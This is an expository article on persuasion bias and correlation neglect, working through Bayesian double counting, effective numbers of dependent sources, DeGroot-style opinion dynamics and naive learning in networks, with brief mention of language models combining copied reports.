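# Persuasion bias: how repeated arguments are counted twice, by people and by AI agents

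## Why a repeated argument should usually count once

Persuasion bias is the tendency to treat each repetition of an argument or report as new evidence. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) introduced the term in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, which models how opinions spread through a network of people who "fail to account for possible repetition in the information they receive". Economists and psychologists have since tested for the bias in experiments on people. More recently, the question has extended to artificial intelligence, because developers now build systems in which one language model forms a judgement from the reports of several others, and some of those reports may be copies. Probability theory gives a fairly exact account of how to count repetitions correctly, which is needed before asking whether people or machines count them wrongly.

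Suppose an analyst reads a supplier's accounts and concludes that the supplier will go bankrupt within the year, because a large loan falls due before its customers pay. She explains this to three colleagues from different departments. Over the following week, each of them separately tells the manager that the supplier is heading for bankruptcy. One mentions the loan, another talks about cash flow, and the third says only that things look bad. The manager has never spoken to the analyst, so it seems to her that three people have reached the same conclusion independently, when all three are passing on the analyst's reading of one set of accounts.

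### Adding up evidence

The manager starts with a prior, which is the probability she gives to bankruptcy before she hears any reports. Suppose it is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that the analyst is right 65% of the time, both when a supplier will fail and when it will survive. The probability of a "bankrupt" report is then 0.65 if the supplier will fail and 0.35 if it will survive. These two probabilities are called likelihoods, and their ratio is 13 to 7. If the analyst reports "bankrupt", the manager uses Bayes' rule and multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. Her new odds of bankruptcy are 13 to 7, a probability of 0.65.

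Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. The log-odds of a claim with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero for an even chance, positive for anything likelier and negative for anything less likely. A report that is right 65% of the time adds 0.619 to the log-odds when it favours the claim and subtracts 0.619 when it goes against it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested language models with reports of this reliability and also used log-odds to state the rule for repetition, which is that each independent report moves the log-odds by the full amount and a verbatim copy does not move it.

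Three independent reports would add 0.619 three times, bringing the odds to about 6.4 to 1 and the probability to 0.865. Three copies of the analyst's report should leave the manager at 0.65, where the first one put her. If she treats the copies as independent, she will think she has a 13.5% chance of being wrong when the true figure is 35%. This gap is the double-counting error, and it grows with every retelling. If she counted ten colleagues with the same story, she would reach 0.998, even though the supplier would be no more likely to fail than before.

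The error can also reverse a decision. Suppose another colleague, whose predictions are right 75% of the time, has talked to the supplier's bank and expects the supplier to survive. Combining his view with the analyst's single report lowers the probability of bankruptcy to 0.38. If that report is mistaken for three independent reports, the probability falls only to 0.68, so bankruptcy still seems more likely than survival, even though the colleague is more reliable than the analyst.

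A person can add the log-odds from two reports if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that, once the truth is fixed, learning that one report is wrong does not change the chance that the other is wrong. The truth has to be fixed because good independent reports will often agree simply by both being right. The manager's three messengers do not meet this condition at all, because if the analyst misread the due date of the loan, all three are wrong.

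Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, illustrates the two situations with a similar example. Three analysts predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, another from bank payment data, and the third from interviews with major suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but all of them relied on one credit-rating report. The votes and the stated confidence may be identical in the two cases. For just two agreeing reports of reliability p, the right answer is p if the second is a copy of the first and p²/[p² + (1 − p)²] if it is independent. At p = 0.65, these are 0.65 and 0.775. Bara proves that a rule whose only inputs are the reports and their reliability must return the same number in both cases, so it misses at least one of the right answers by at least half the gap between them, here about 0.06. The manager therefore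 has to find out where her colleagues got their information, because listening more closely to their arguments won't solve the problem.

### Between a copy and an independent report

Most real reports are only partly independent. Two accountants with the same training, reading the same ledger, will make some of the same mistakes and some of their own. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones, which is the effective number of reports.

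In the simplest case one can derive it in a few lines. Let k reports each estimate the same quantity, say the supplier's cash reserves. Each estimate has an error of variance v, and the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, which runs here from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Since the reports are interchangeable, the sensible way to combine them is to take their average. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. There are k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Averaging divides the sum by k, and therefore its variance by k²:

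variance of the average = [kv + k(k − 1)ρv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent estimates would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0 the effective number is k, and with ρ = 1 it is 1 however many reports arrive. At ρ = 0.6, ten reports are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.56 independent reports, and a hundred are worth 1.66. As k grows, the effective number approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ, which is 1.67 at ρ = 0.6. Clemen and Winkler call such upper limits "remarkably low" in their abstract.

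The ceiling exists because averaging reduces errors that differ from reader to reader but not an error in the source they all read. In Bara's version of the model, every report descends from one source that has its own error, and each reader adds a separate error in reading it. The correlation ρ is the share of a report's total variance that comes from the source. Suppose the source's error has variance 6 and each reader's error has variance 4, so one report has variance 10. If someone averages the reports of ten readers, the readers' part shrinks from 4 to 0.4 while the source's part stays at 6. The total is 6.4, which is where the 10/6.4 above comes from. If the readers also tend to misread in the same way, as Bara expects of AI agents built on one underlying model, part of their own error is shared too and the ceiling drops further. With half of the reading variance shared, the ceiling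 in this example falls from 1.67 independent reports to 1.25.

A similar limit applies to votes. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a large enough jury of independent members, each a little better than chance, will almost certainly reach the right verdict by majority. Bara points to a 2004 model by Dietrich and List in which this can fail because the jurors see only a common body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding more jurors doesn't help, even if they are all perfectly competent.

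People's judgments can be correlated even when no one has copied or been careless. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled the correlation between two judges as a function of five quantities and found that the central one was how strongly the facts available to the judges correlate with each other. In one study they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast its yearly number of advertising pages, and their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. Other studies they list found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and above 0.8 in economics and sports forecasting.

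These figures can't go straight into the formula, because they are correlations between judgements and the derivation above uses correlations between errors. Two flawless forecasters would agree perfectly without making any errors. An older formula, which Broomell and Budescu credit to Hogarth (1978), does use the correlation between judgements. It compares how closely the group's average tracks the truth with how closely a typical member does. For thirteen judges at 0.60, the squared correlation with the truth is about 1.6 times as high for the average as for one judge, which is a modest gain from twelve additional people.

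The effective-number formula is exact for errors that follow a normal distribution, with equal variances and the same correlation between every pair, but Bara warns against applying it unchanged to other kinds of evidence. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that for probability judgements in general, one can sometimes calculate the equivalent number of independent experts exactly and sometimes only put bounds on it.

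The manager's reports are yes-or-no, and Shao and colleagues give exact values for this case. They model a source that is right with some probability and three reports of what it said, each of which may accidentally reverse the message. They vary the source's error rate and the reports' error rate together, so that a single report is always right 65% of the time and only the dependence between the reports changes. The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports, in units of one independent report, next to the value from the formula for normal errors. The last column converts the exact weight into the manager's probability, starting from an even prior.

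| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight by the formula for normal errors | Probability after the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 3 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 0.688 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1 | 0.650 |

The formula is right at both ends and gives somewhat too much weight in between. The weight also falls quickly as correlation rises, and a correlation of 0.3 already removes well over half of what the second and third reports would have added.

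In the office example, a correlation of 0.3 describes an analyst who is right about 75% of the time and colleagues who each garble her message about one time in five. Their agreement makes it likelier that she really did say "bankrupt", so it can raise the manager's confidence towards the analyst's own reliability, about 0.75, but no higher. The top row of the table describes an analyst who is never wrong and colleagues who garble her message 35% of the time. The three reports then have a common source but are still independent evidence, because all of the error arises in passing the message on. A manager who counted that source once would stop at 0.65, when the three reports together justify 0.865. Reports should therefore be discounted for mistakes they may share. A common source is usually a good sign of such mistakes, but it does not guarantee them.

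### What a repetition can carry

A colleague who repeats an argument to the manager may also be telling her that he believes it, or that he has worked through it himself, and these deserve different weights.

The content of a repeated argument gives a listener no new reason to change her opinion, provided that she understood it the first time and still remembers it. If she missed the point about the loan at the first meeting and understands it at the third, her opinion should change at the third, but only by as much as it would have changed had she understood it at the first. Bara makes this exact using conditional mutual information, which measures how much one more report would reduce a person's uncertainty about the truth when she already has the others. For a pure repetition the measure is zero, however it is worded. A companion result is that any number of retellings, summaries and translations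 of one body of evidence cannot together contain more information about the truth than the evidence did. They can still include things that the first summary left out, so a second reading of a long document can be worthwhile.

A person's willingness to pass on an argument is a separate fact from the argument itself. How much this endorsement should count depends on what he would have done with a bad argument. A colleague with some knowledge of the trade might repeat the analyst's warning 90% of the time if the supplier were really failing and 60% of the time if it were not, because in the second case he would sometimes notice that something was off. His repeating it multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the manager's estimate of the probability that the supplier is failing from 0.65 to about 0.74. A colleague who passes on everything he hears is equally likely to repeat the warning in both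 cases, so his endorsement leaves her estimate unchanged. The manager also can't simply add endorsements together, because the third colleague may be relying on the second one's approval.

A language model's paraphrase is sometimes more than a repetition. Bara notes that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it from what it learned in training. The paraphrase then contains some information, reliable or not, that the original lacked, even though the model consulted no new document.

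Independent checking justifies the most added weight, provided the reasoning is easy to get wrong. The usual example is an exam. Several students work the same problem, so in one sense they all have the same evidence, yet a student who doubts her answer is right to become more confident when she hears that two capable classmates got it too. Suppose each student solves the problem correctly 60% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. Two students who work separately will agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on a wrong answer only 1.6% of the time, so if they agree, the chance that they are right is about 96%.

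That number assumes that students who make mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong answer. If the problem leads everyone who goes wrong to the same answer, two students agree on a wrong answer 16% of the time, and the chance that an agreed answer is right drops to 0.69. If one student copied from the other, the chance stays at 0.6. If the question paper has a misprint, the whole class may agree on a correct solution to the wrong problem, and checking their working won't correct the misprint.

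Counting the argument once is therefore a sensible default for the manager, though she should depart from it when she has a reason. Her three colleagues heard the story over lunch. None of them checked the accounts, and each would probably have repeated the argument even if it were weak. If one of them had recalculated the dates from the ledger, his report would deserve some extra weight, and more if the calculation was difficult.

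### Neighbouring ideas

Writers do not always distinguish persuasion bias from correlation neglect, the broader error of treating reports as independent when they share a source or a mistake. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested people for this broader error in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, with the news media in mind, where many outlets repeat one story. Persuasion bias is correlation neglect caused by repetition. A manager who counts three retellings of one argument as three arguments commits both errors, while a manager who trusts three separate calculations that all rely on the same faulty price index commits only correlation neglect.

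Conformity means yielding to a majority, and it can happen without any mistake about the evidence. A person may go along with the majority to avoid standing out, without changing her private belief.

In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why. At some point it becomes reasonable to follow the earlier choices and disregard one's own evidence. Later choices then no longer show what the people making them knew, so the group can end up wrong even if everyone reasons correctly.

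## From averaging opinions to the theory of persuasion bias, 1956 to 2003

The theory of persuasion bias grew out of models in which people repeatedly tell each other their opinions and adjust them after every round, unlike people in an information cascade. The psychologist John French published an early one in 1956. As *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) recounts, French had each person replace her opinion with the plain average of her own and the ones she heard. He wanted to measure social power, a person's ability to move the group's final opinion. He also listed conditions under which a group would agree, but he didn't prove them. The mathematician Frank Harary corrected and proved them in 1959.

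The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the model its general form in 1974, as a procedure for finding a consensus among people's probability judgements. He let people give different weights to different colleagues. The DeGroot rule is

x(t+1) = T x(t)

where x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds of talk and T is a table of weights. Each person has a row in T, which shows how she divides her trust among the people she hears, including herself. The entries in a row are never negative and add up to 1.

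Suppose three people in the manager's company, A, B and C, estimate the supplier's cash reserves, each from a different source. B works with both of the others, but A and C never speak to each other. Everyone gives equal weight to each opinion she hears, so the table T is:

| Listener | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

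A starts with an estimate of 12 million dollars, B with 44 million and C with 34 million. Applying the rule repeatedly gives these opinions, in millions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 44 | 34 |
| After round 1 | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| After round 2 | 29 | 32.3 | 34.5 |
| After round 3 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.4 |
| After round 4 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| In the long run | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The average of the three starting estimates is 30, so the group has agreed on a number that is somewhat too close to B's.

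### When opinions converge, and to what

*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) gives two conditions that together guarantee agreement. The network has to be strongly connected, meaning that everyone's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through others. It also has to be aperiodic, which rules out opinions that circulate forever without mixing. For example, if two people with opinions of 12 and 44 each adopted the other's opinion entirely, they would swap numbers every round and never agree. In a strongly connected network, one person who gives some weight to her own opinion is enough to prevent this.

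A group's eventual consensus can be calculated from a weighted average of opinions that stays the same from round to round. Let w be a row of weights that add up to 1. After a round of talk, the weighted average is w x(t+1), which equals wT x(t). If wT = w, this equals w x(t) whatever the opinions were, so the average always keeps its starting value, w x(0). In the long run everyone holds the same opinion, and because the weights add up to 1, the weighted average equals that opinion. The consensus is therefore w x(0). The entries of w are the influence weights, and each one is the share of a person's starting opinion in the consensus.

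For the three colleagues, the equation for A is w_A = w_A/2 + w_B/3, so B's weight is one and a half times A's. It is also one and a half times C's. The influence weights are therefore 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the consensus is (2 × 12 + 3 × 44 + 2 × 34)/7 = 32.

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) connects these weights to a random walk that traces a person's opinion backwards. At each step, the walk moves from a person to one of the people she listened to, with a probability equal to the weight she gave them. After many steps, the chance of being at B is 3/7, wherever the walk began. People gain influence when others listen to them, especially when those listeners are influential themselves.

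### The 2003 model

DeGroot's rule takes the weights as given and includes no true value for the group to estimate. DeMarzo and colleagues added a true value and a reason for the weights. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, restated this model before testing it in a laboratory. Each of N people wants to know an unknown quantity θ, such as the supplier's reserves. Person i starts with a private signal, which is θ plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Each person assigns a precision to every signal she hears, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The people she hears, herself included, are her listening set.

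In the first round, each person learns the signals of everyone in her listening set and averages them, weighting each by its precision. This is correct Bayesian updating if she has the precisions right and knew nothing else about θ beforehand. A normal signal x with precision π contributes −π(x − θ)²/2 to the log-likelihood of θ. Since the errors are independent, these contributions add up, just as log-odds do, and their sum is highest when θ equals the precision-weighted average. The precision of that average is the sum of the signals' precisions. In the example, all three precisions are equal, so plain averages are right. A's 28 is the best estimate from 12 and 44, and B's 30 is the best estimate from all three signals.

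The error begins in the second round, when people apply the same weights to opinions that are no longer independent. A now hears that B's estimate is 30. A has already used two of the signals in that estimate, her own 12 and B's 44, so only C's 34 is new to her. A should adopt B's opinion, because it draws on all three signals and hers draws on only two. Instead, she again gives the two opinions equal weight and arrives at 29, in which her own signal and B's each count for 5/12 and C's for 1/6.

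B loses more. He already has the best possible estimate, and the opinions he now hears from A and C contain only signals he has used before. But he treats them as new information and moves from 30 to 32.3.

If all three were perfectly rational and knew who listens to whom, they would finish in the second round. A would multiply B's 30 by three to get 90, subtract 12 and 44, and find that C's signal was 34. C could work out A's signal in the same way, and all three would stay at 30. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that N rational people in a strongly connected network need at most N² rounds to reach the best estimate, and Brandts and colleagues used this result to decide how long to run their experiment. The bound holds because everything a person can learn from the conversation is some combination of the N starting signals, so each person can learn something new at most N times. If nobody learns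 anything in a round, everyone will repeat herself in the next one, and nothing will change after that.

DeMarzo and colleagues assume that people don't do this because keeping track of repetition is too hard. Even among three people, the number of routes information can take grows quickly. If keeping one's own opinion counts as a step, 5 chains of retelling lead to A's opinion after two rounds, and 5,741 after ten. A could use algebra instead of listing them, but only if she knew the whole network. If she isn't sure whether B also talks to C, or to someone she has never met, she can't tell what went into B's 30. People could in principle learn about the network and θ at the same time, but *Learning in Local Networks* calls this infeasible for all but the simplest networks.

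DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2000) offered another interpretation of the assumption in *A Model of Persuasion*, an earlier version of the theory. In this interpretation, people act as though those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with valuable information. A's sample contains B but not C, so she gives C's knowledge too little weight.

The full calculation is so difficult that people probably don't do it, but that is weaker evidence that they make no correction at all. Even without knowing the network, A could realise that B's second opinion includes what she told him, and give it less weight. The 2003 model rules out even this rough correction, so it is best understood as an extreme case.

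### Who gains influence

DeMarzo and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, everyone's beliefs converge to the same weighted average of the starting beliefs. The weights w solve wT = w, as in DeGroot's model. When the precision of each signal is known, however, there is also a correct set of weights, proportional to precision. Three equally precise signals should each get a weight of 1/3.

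A second theorem gives the exact condition under which naive updating produces the correct weights. For every person in the network, the weights that her listeners, including herself, give to their own opinions must add up to 1. A network that meets this condition is balanced. The condition follows from inserting the correct weights into wT = w. If w_j is proportional to the precision π_j, listener j contributes to person i's weight an amount proportional to π_j × π_i divided by the total precision in j's listening set. Summed over all of i's listeners, these amounts must equal π_i. Dividing both sides by π_i leaves, for each listener j, π_j divided by the total precision j hears. This is the weight j gives to herself, so these weights must sum to 1.

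A's total is 1/2 from A plus 1/3 from B, or 5/6. C's total is also 5/6, while B's is 4/3. The group therefore repeats B's signal too much and those of A and C too little. In a circle of four people who each hear both neighbours and themselves, every total is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, and each signal has the correct influence of 1/4. The people in the circle still count the same information repeatedly, but they do so equally for every signal.

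When all listening is mutual and people agree on the precisions, each person's influence is proportional to the precision of her own signal multiplied by the total precision of everyone she hears, herself included. If A's signal were four times as precise as each of the other two, A's weight would be 20/28, B's 6/28 and C's 2/28, or about 71%, 21% and 7%. The correct weights would be 67%, 17% and 17%. A's accuracy accounts for most of her influence, but C gets less than half of her correct weight because her signal can reach A only through B.

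Suppose B heads a department and ten colleagues talk only to him. With equally precise signals, the same formula gives B an influence of 11/31, or 35%, although he holds only one of eleven signals. As the department grows, his influence falls toward 1/3 but never below it, so adding colleagues does little to reduce the effect of his mistakes. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, showed that as a society grows, naive opinions converge to the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

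The number of people who hear someone can be a misleading measure of that person's influence when listening goes in one direction. Brandts and colleagues describe a network of four people who all hear themselves. Person 1 also hears person 4, person 2 hears 1 and 3, person 3 hears everyone, and person 4 hears 1 and 3. The influence weights of persons 1 to 4 are about 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. Persons 3 and 4 each have two other listeners, but person 4 has nearly twice the influence because one of those listeners is person 1, whom everybody hears. In the model, person 3 gains no influence from listening to the whole group. *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), however, found in experiments that listening to many people also raised a person's influence.

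### Too much confidence in a nearly correct answer

Unequal influence may reduce a group's accuracy only slightly. If the three colleagues' starting estimates are independent and each has variance v, their consensus has variance v(4 + 9 + 4)/49, or about 0.347v, compared with 0.333v for the best possible estimate. Their consensus is about as accurate as an ideal group's would be with 2.88 independent estimates.

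Their confidence is much further off. The DeGroot rule tracks people's estimates but not how sure they are, so working out their confidence requires an assumption about how they add up precision. A cautious assumption is that each person counts every opinion she hears from someone else as one more independent signal, as precise as the original ones. After ten rounds, A would think she had 11 signals and B, who hears two people in each round, would think he had 21, although the whole group has only three.

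Suppose each starting estimate has a standard deviation of 15 million dollars. A correct 95% range around the consensus of 32 million would then extend about 17 million in each direction, but A would report about 9 million each way and B about 6 million. Ranges that narrow would contain the true value about 68% of the time for A and 53% for B. B is the most overconfident of the three because B has spoken to the most people.

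This problem remains even when nobody has too much influence. If A and C also talked to each other, the network would be balanced and all three would reach 30 in the first round. Their estimate would then stay at 30 and show no sign of the problem, but in every further round each would hear two colleagues agree with her and count that as two more signals.

The count would grow even faster if people believed each other's claims about precision. After the first round, A and B correctly say that their opinions are worth two and three signals, respectively. If A adds these together, she will think her opinion is worth five signals after the second round, 12 after the third and 29 after the fourth.

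### Why opinions line up on one spectrum

The second main result of DeMarzo and colleagues' 2003 paper is that when a group discusses several issues at once, the differences that remain before it reaches a consensus generally fall along a single line. On every issue, the same people are at the two ends and the same people are in the middle.

To see why, we can split the opinions of A, B and C into patterns that keep their shape from round to round. Each pattern is an eigenvector of T, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of talk multiplies it. The example has three patterns. The first, (1, 1, 1), is agreement. Its eigenvalue is 1, so it never fades. The second, (1, 0, −1), has A and C on opposite sides and B exactly between them. Its eigenvalue is 1/2, so each round halves it. The third, (3, −4, 3), has A and C on one side and B on the other. Its eigenvalue is −1/6, so each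 round shrinks it to a sixth of its size and swaps the two sides.

The estimates of the supplier's reserves are a mixture of these patterns:

x(t) = 32 × (1, 1, 1) − 11 × (1/2)^t × (1, 0, −1) − 3 × (−1/6)^t × (3, −4, 3)

B starts with the highest of the three estimates, 44. His disagreement with A and C nearly disappears within two or three rounds because both of them talk to him directly. The difference between A and C shrinks more slowly because they can influence each other only through B. After four rounds, A is at 31.3, C is at 32.7, and B is almost exactly halfway between them.

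Suppose the three also discuss how many weeks late the supplier's next delivery will be. A expects eight weeks, while B and C each expect one. After four rounds, A expects 3.22 weeks, B 3.00 and C 2.78. B started in agreement with C but is now in the middle on this issue too. On a plot of reserves against delay, the three people would start at the corners of a triangle and end up very nearly on a straight line.

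The same thing would happen with any other issue, because the same table T applies to each issue separately. The network determines who is at the ends and who is in the middle, while whether A is at the high or the low end on a given issue depends on the starting opinions. In this group, A becomes the person who expects low reserves and long delays, even if reserves and delays are unrelated. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) shows this for a standard form of the DeGroot model. When the opinions are rescaled to keep the disagreement from vanishing, they converge under mild conditions to a pattern set by the second eigenvector, whatever the starting opinions were.

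Opinions line up along a single dimension only when one pattern of disagreement shrinks more slowly than all the others. Some networks have no such pattern. In the balanced circle of four, the three patterns of disagreement have eigenvalues of 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. All three shrink at the same speed, so a disagreement that starts out with several dimensions keeps them.

The disagreement between A and C shrinks from 22 million dollars to 1.4 million in four rounds. The model can explain divisions that last for years only if groups hardly talk to each other. With a second eigenvalue of 0.99, for instance, the disagreement takes 69 rounds to halve. Even then it eventually vanishes, which is hard to reconcile with real politics. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a variant in 1990 that avoids this. As *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (2025) describes it, each person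 also has an internal opinion that stays constant while the opinion she expresses changes.

A shared spectrum could also arise because the issues really are connected. Someone who thinks the supplier is short of cash has good reason to expect late deliveries, and might hold both views without any influence from the network. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) adds such links between issues to the DeGroot model and finds that they can make opinions on different issues converge or polarise. Models of this kind are still rare, and *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* identifies only one earlier example. The two explanations lead to different predictions when issues have no logical connection, or when people move to a different network. *Communication and the emergence of a unidimensional world* (Louis, Troumpounis and Tsakas, 2023)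 tested the simpler model in a laboratory and found the predicted single dimension when people on a fixed network always trusted the same neighbours.

### Politics, marketing and finance

The most direct political application of the model is to the left-right spectrum. Many people's views on taxes predict their views on immigration or policing, although the questions are quite different. In the 2003 model, this correlation arises without a shared ideology, as long as the same people discuss all the subjects and disagreement across one division in the network fades more slowly than the rest. A person's place on the spectrum then depends on whom she talks to. Someone with friends on both sides should be a moderate on most issues, even where her own information would have put her at one end.

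Under persuasion bias, influence doesn't depend on accuracy alone, which is why it matters to campaigns and advertisers. The extreme case is a source that repeats one message and never listens. Suppose A, B and C have agreed that the reserves are 32 million dollars, and then a sales representative from the supplier starts telling A in every round that they are 60 million. A gives equal weight to his claim, her own opinion and B's. After ten rounds, A is at 52.8 million, B at 47.4 and C at 44.9, although neither B nor C has ever spoken to the representative. If he keeps going, all three will eventually believe his number. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* illustrates the same effect with a stubborn agent who attracts everyone else's opinions.

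A should have counted the representative's claim only once, and given it little weight even then, because he has a motive to exaggerate. Under the naive rule, repetition makes up for his low credibility. If A gave him a weight of only 1/100, she and her colleagues would still reach 60 million, but more slowly. This probably overstates the effect on real people, who sometimes stop listening to advertisements. But it shows how a message can spread well beyond its first audience when people pass on their blended opinions without saying where they got them.

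A political party can achieve something similar by having many speakers make the same point. Listeners who treat the speakers as independent sources give the claim too much weight from the first round. The model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all starting signals are independent and that double counting begins in the second round.

The 2000 version of the theory deals with financial markets. DeMarzo and colleagues found that traders in their model profit from being influential as well as from being accurate. One plausible reason is that a trader who knows others will move towards her opinion can buy before they do. When people choose whom to listen to, an inaccurate trader can also remain influential for a long time. Under the naive rule, listeners never compare a source's past reports with what happened.

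### How much depends on the assumptions

The most frequent objection to DeGroot models is that people don't keep their weights fixed, but *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022) points out that the 2003 consensus result doesn't require constant weights. Suppose people become more stubborn with time and in each round move only a fraction λ of the way from their old opinion to the one the rule would give them. This replaces T with (1 − λ)I + λT, where I is the table in which everyone listens only to herself. Multiplying w by the new table still gives w, so the influence weights and the patterns of disagreement stay the same, but the group takes longer to agree. If λ shrinks too fast, opinions can freeze before the group reaches a consensus.

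This works because everyone gives more weight to her own opinion at the same rate and still divides her remaining trust in the same proportions. Less is known about what happens when weights change more freely. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) reports that researchers had found only sufficient conditions for convergence with changing weights, and no complete account.

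Fixed weights are a more serious problem when people learn at different speeds. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) notes that models of this type usually assume that everyone starts with some information. Suppose B starts with none, and A and C know this. The precision of his signal is zero, so they correctly give him no weight in the first round. By the second round, B has heard from both of them and has the best estimate in the group. With fixed weights, A and C continue to ignore him, and the group never agrees. Real colleagues would presumably start listening to B once he had information.

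Most of the bias comes from repetition rather than from the fixed weights. Suppose A, B and C update their weights in every round and trust each opinion in proportion to the number of signals its holder claims to have. B's second opinion now counts for more than A's, as it should. But the three still overlook the overlap between the opinions, and B's influence on the final consensus is about 41%, compared with 43% under fixed weights and the correct 33%.

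*Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) examines people who learn about something that keeps changing and who choose their weights well as it changes. A person's influence then depends much more on the quality of her signals than on how many neighbours she has. Well-connected people therefore have an advantage in the 2003 model partly because listeners never reconsider whom to trust.

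The model's second weakness is that it assumes nobody remembers who said what. In each round, people combine their one current opinion with the ones they hear, and nobody can tell from the number 30 that A's 12 went into it. If the colleagues instead passed on a list, with entries such as "12 million, from A" and "34 million, from C", each of them could remove the duplicates, and all three would have the complete list after two rounds. The list records lineage, meaning the original source of each report. People do remember some of this, particularly in small groups and over short periods. The model fits better where opinions have passed through so many people that even a careful listener could not trace their origin.

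The third simplification is that people exchange only numbers, not arguments. If B explains that he raised his estimate because C saw a large payment come in, A learns that C is the source and can recognise the payment when she hears about it again. She could not do this from a number alone, so the model may overstate the bias in conversations where people give their reasons. But reasons can also hide repetition. If C mentions "a large payment" and B later talks about "healthier accounts", A may think she has heard two arguments when there was only one.

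Representing opinions as numbers also limits which questions the model can describe. Averaging is the right way to combine independent estimates of a quantity, but not independent judgements of whether something is true. If two people each put the chance of bankruptcy at 0.65 on independent evidence, both should move to 0.775, as the previous section showed, but averaging would leave them at 0.65. For true-or-false questions, the corresponding naive rule is to add everyone's log-odds in each round.

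With this rule, repetition changes people's opinions, not only their confidence in them. Suppose A, B and C each receive an independent signal of bankruptcy that is right 65% of the time. Together the three signals justify a probability of 0.865. If the colleagues add up the log-odds they hear, after three rounds A will have counted the equivalent of 12 signals and will put the chance of bankruptcy at 0.9994.

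## When naive updating still finds the truth, 2010 to 2021

In the example of the three colleagues, double counting moved the group's estimate of the supplier's reserves from 30 million dollars to 32 million. Golub and Jackson found that naive people in a large society can all come very close to the truth without correcting for repetition. But Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, found that a long line of naive people can become certain of a falsehood. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who hears whom, and in what order.

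### Averaging in a large society

Golub and Jackson keep the DeGroot rule and, like DeMarzo and colleagues, assume that people's starting errors are independent and zero on average. They consider a series of ever larger societies and call the series wise if, for any margin, however small, the chance that the consensus misses the truth by more than that margin shrinks to zero. Their main theorem is that the series is wise exactly when the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

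The proof is short. The consensus is the average of the starting opinions, weighted by influence. If each starting error has a variance of at most v, the variance of the consensus is at most v times the sum of the squared influence weights. No weight is larger than the largest one, w_max, so each squared weight is at most w_max times the weight itself. Since the weights add up to 1,

variance of the consensus ≤ v(w₁² + w₂² + …) ≤ v × w_max

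By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the consensus misses the truth by more than d is at most this variance divided by d². If w_max shrinks to zero, so does the chance of a large error. But suppose one person always keeps an influence of at least 1/3, like the department head whose colleagues talk only to him. His error then adds at least a ninth of its variance to the variance of the consensus, however many colleagues he has.

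Suppose a company has a thousand employees, and whenever one listens to another, the other listens back. Each employee hears between 5 and 20 people, including herself, and gives them all equal weight. Her influence on the consensus is then proportional to the number of people she hears, so nobody's influence exceeds 0.4%, and the consensus is at least as accurate as the average of 250 independent estimates. DeMarzo and colleagues had shown that naive averaging makes the best possible use of information only if the network is exactly balanced, which this one probably isn't. But a thousand estimates contain enough information that the group can waste three quarters of it and still be very accurate.

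Repetition does little harm to accuracy here because a signal that circulates more often gains weight only by reducing the weight of the others. But the theorem doesn't cover confidence, and the employees could still be far too sure of their answer, as the three colleagues were.

A small group that everyone hears can prevent a society from becoming wise. Suppose everyone outside the group gives its members a combined weight of at least α, and let W be the group's total influence. A person's influence is the sum of her listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives her. The people outside have a total influence of 1 − W, so W must be at least α(1 − W), which gives

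W ≥ α / (1 + α)

If everyone gives four commentators a combined weight of 10%, the four together have at least 9.1% of the influence, and one of them has at least 2.3%. These minimums are the same whether the group has a thousand people or a billion. Golub and Jackson prove the same bound for indirect attention, as when people hear the commentators only through friends.

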